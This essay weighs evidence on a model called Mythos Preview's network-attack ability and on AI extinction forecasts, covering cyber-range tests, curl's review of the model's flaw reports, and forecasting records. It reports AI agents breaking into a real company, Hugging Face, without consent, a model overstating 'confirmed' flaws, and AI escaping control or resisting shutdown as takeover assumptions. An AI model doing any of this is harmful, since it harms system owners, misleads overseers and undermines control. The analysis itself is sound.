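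The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. If a model's true success rate were 45 per cent, about a quarter of ten-attempt tests would produce three or fewer successes, and about a quarter would produce six or more, so luck could explain the rise from three to six on The Last Ones. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence of progress.

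Marcus made a separate objection about reliability that month in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He complained that a popular graph from the evaluation group METR measured the length of software tasks that models complete only half the time. His objection is fair, because a company that needs dependable work cannot use a program that fails that often. But in the institute's collection of small hacking exercises, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, though each would take a human expert at least eight hours. So the model was reliable at this narrow kind of work. These results do not address Marcus's other warning, that success at programming is little evidence of AI's ability to do most other jobs.

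The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no defenders and little of the usual protective software, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers told the model to attack and gave it a way into the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once it was inside, but did not know whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

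Daniel Stenberg got a less impressive result from a real program. He founded curl, free software that moves data across the internet and runs in billions of phones, cars and televisions. In blog posts collected with *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), he describes a Mythos scan of curl's 178,000 lines of code. The model reported five "confirmed" security flaws. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity flaw. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

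Stenberg decided that the excitement was "primarily marketing", but cautioned that he had seen the model's work on only one program. That program, curl, was an unusually hard test because other AI tools had already led to between two and three hundred fixes over the previous eight to ten months, so the easiest flaws were gone. He also thought AI tools were far better at finding flaws than older software. By late May his team had confirmed twelve flaws for its next release, most of them from sources other than Mythos, and he was working so many hours that his wife was worried. His experience counts against the idea that Mythos was unique, but it supports the broader warning that AI was making it much easier to find flaws.

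The institute's results support a similar middle view. Mythos Preview was a real advance on earlier models, since an attacker who wants to take over the whole network must complete the last steps as well as the first 16. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's May results. Anthropic had correctly predicted that other developers would soon have similar models.

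### Counting the origins

The figure of "thousands" of flaws came only from Anthropic, however many newspapers repeated it. Some individual flaws have better support. Anthropic named software whose maintainers had already repaired the flaws it described, and anyone can examine the repairs. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document that is practically impossible to match with a different document. When Anthropic releases the details, outsiders can recalculate the code and confirm that the company had written the same details in April. The hash prevents Anthropic from later adding someone else's discovery to its list, but it doesn't show that the flaw is serious.

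Sceptics' reports may also rest on the same evidence. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* collects several. The head of Hugging Face reported that small, cheap models had reproduced much of the analysis when given the flaws Anthropic had highlighted. The security expert Stanislav Fort found that all eight existing models he tried could detect one of the flaws, in the operating system FreeBSD. These descriptions are so similar that they may refer to the same experiment. If Marcus and Schneier were also relying on it, the four sceptics would have only one piece of evidence between them.

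Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code, when asked about that code, is also much easier for a model than finding the flaw in millions of lines. If a program has 10,000 sections and one serious flaw, a tool that raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the sound sections will produce about 100 false alarms along with the real one. The same tool could look perfect in a test that showed it only the faulty section. To show that small models equal Mythos, an experimenter would have to run them all on the whole program and count the false alarms.

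Warnings of extinction come from fewer independent sources than they appear to. Coxon and Hubinger worked at the same company. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* recounts that Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent "not unreasonable" when a BBC interviewer asked him about it. Hinton had thought about the danger for years, so his opinion matters, but agreeing with a number is weaker evidence than arriving at it separately. A listener who treats the two men's opinions as independent may be counting some of the same reasoning twice.

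### What did the claim cost?

Anthropic gave up revenue by not selling Mythos Preview to everyone. It also offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that maintain free software. The donation is easier to value, because a company that gives away use of a model pays for the computing time rather than the full price.

Some of this cost was also an investment. Once the free use ran out, participating organisations would pay $25 for every million tokens (pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. Some of the richest companies in the world were among them, and they now had a reason to become regular customers. As with GPT-2, holding the model back could be both a precaution and an advertisement. On 6 October Anthropic announced that approved security professionals would be able to use its most capable models through a larger programme.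 A company might do this because it feared the first months most or because it wanted to sell to these professionals, so the decision does little to show which motive mattered more. The training pauses of 2026 are better evidence of sincerity, because they produced nothing to sell.

Marcus and Schneier lost little by doubting the announcement, and Hugging Face had an interest in showing that freely available models were as good. Stenberg wanted more companies to pay for work on curl, and a frightening report might have helped him ask. But he admits that he takes criticism of curl personally, so he may have welcomed a short list of flaws.

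### Three claims about one model

The tests support the claim that Mythos Preview can attack networks under laboratory conditions. People drew two much larger conclusions from its abilities, and both need evidence that the tests could not provide.

Anthropic itself wrote that the model's abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. The company was moving from a result about software to a conclusion about national power, although a lead in a technology is not the same as a decisive strategic advantage, the power to dominate every rival. To give a country that advantage, a model like Mythos would have to defeat professionally defended networks and do enough damage to stop the other country from recovering or striking back. The country would also have to stay ahead, but a second American company matched the first Mythos version's result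 on The Last Ones within weeks. Rivals could use similar models to find and repair their own flaws. A government that secretly collected thousands of flaws might still do great harm before anyone repaired them. That risk is a good reason to protect hospitals and power stations now, but nobody has shown that such an attack would win a war.

The claim that such systems could end humanity depends on both what they can do and what they would do without instructions. The institute's testers had ordered the model to attack, so their results don't show whether it would have attacked unasked. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is more relevant, because OpenAI's agents broke into a real company that had never agreed to be a target. It is also evidence from outside the laboratory that AI agents can break into at least some working systems.

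Sceptics blame people for that attack. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* points to poor security. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) argues that the humans in charge of such systems encouraged the behaviour and then stopped watching. Both explanations may be right, but they are only partly reassuring, because careless engineers and weak passwords are common and an AI that did serious harm would probably take advantage of them.

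Still, breaking into a company is very far from causing human extinction. Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at the research organisation RAND examined three routes to extinction, through nuclear weapons, disease and deliberate changes to the climate. According to the Los Angeles Times, they could not rule extinction out, but found that all three routes would require human action and that anyone attempting them would face major obstacles. Success in a simulated company network does not show that an AI could overcome those obstacles. The ability to break into networks would at most make one part of such a plan easier, such as stealing information from a laboratory.

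### Forecasting records

A speaker who has often been right deserves more attention, but both optimists and sceptics about the speed of AI progress have made large mistakes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute later studied a different panel of experts and reported in 2026 that, judging by recent test results, its median member still appeared to be substantially underestimating progress.

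The scenario "AI 2027" erred in the other direction. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that progress had run at roughly two-thirds of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event predicted to be two years away would take about three. The project deserves credit for making predictions precise enough to grade and for publishing an unwelcome result, though it graded its own predictions.

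Marcus's record is harder to score. In 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, he published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". AI then improved enormously. He replies that the essay was about the limits of making models bigger, and credits many recent gains to other tools, such as programs that run and check a model's code. This may be true, but a reader who took the title as a forecast about AI as a whole would have been badly wrong. He made a clearer forecast in May 2026 about the Remote Labor Index, which measures how much online freelance work an AI can complete. He guessed that Mythos would score below 20 per cent, and perhaps below 10, so a score above 20 would prove him wrong.

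Several of his arguments bear on the claim that AI could cause extinction by 2030. He thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon. According to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he also argues that most insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields in which they expect it to happen. He distrusts extrapolation too. An eight-pound baby may double its weight in its first four months, but if it kept doubling at that rate, it would weigh a trillion pounds soon after its twelfth birthday. AI progress might slow for lack of chips or electricity, or because methods that work for programming fail elsewhere.

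Marcus's comparison with a baby is a good reply to anyone who extrapolates a trend over decades. It is weaker against a two-year forecast, since Moore's law held for much longer than that. Marcus also doesn't know when the slowdown will come any better than the people he criticises. His point about expertise is stronger, though biologists and generals may not know what a much better AI could do, so reporters would have to consult AI experts as well.

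Even a perfect record of predicting AI progress would be weak evidence that a person's p(doom) is accurate, because that estimate also depends on events that have never happened. Suppose two forecasters each see a 90 per cent chance that AI will surpass people at most mental work this century. The first thinks such an AI would have a 50 per cent chance of escaping control and, if it escaped, a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. Her p(doom) is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 22.5 per cent. The second puts those two chances at 5 and 2 per cent, which gives 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.09 per cent.

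The two forecasters could make identical forecasts about every test of AI's abilities for years and still differ by a factor of 250 on the probability of extinction. Similarly, the sceptics and the concerned experts in the institute's eight-week debate had almost equal expectations of very capable AI but very different estimates of its dangers. The benchmark results of the past few years are a reason to take forecasts of fast progress seriously. But the two forecasters disagree mostly about whether people could keep control of AI, and benchmark results are much weaker evidence about that.

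### When could the claim fail?

Outsiders could test Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview in several ways. The company promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and, where it could, on the flaws its partners had fixed. Outsiders could also easily test its prediction that such abilities would soon spread by checking whether another company's model matched Mythos before long.

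Warnings of extinction are harder to test. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, so if people are still alive in 2031, he can say that it could have happened. Hubinger's figure is more exact but barely easier to test. Suppose a reader thinks the true chance of extinction within ten years is equally likely to be 10 per cent or zero. If everyone survives until 2036, the reader's confidence in the 10 per cent figure should fall only from 50 per cent to about 47, because survival was 90 per cent likely even if that figure was right.

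People can test some of the assumptions behind forecasts of human extinction from AI without waiting for a catastrophe. A forecast may require AI agents to break into defended systems, for example, or to resist attempts to shut them down. The AI Security Institute has said that it is adding active defences to its simulated networks, which would help to test the first of these. Vermeer is therefore too sweeping in calling such forecasts "prophecies" on the grounds that each relies on critical assumptions that nobody can test.
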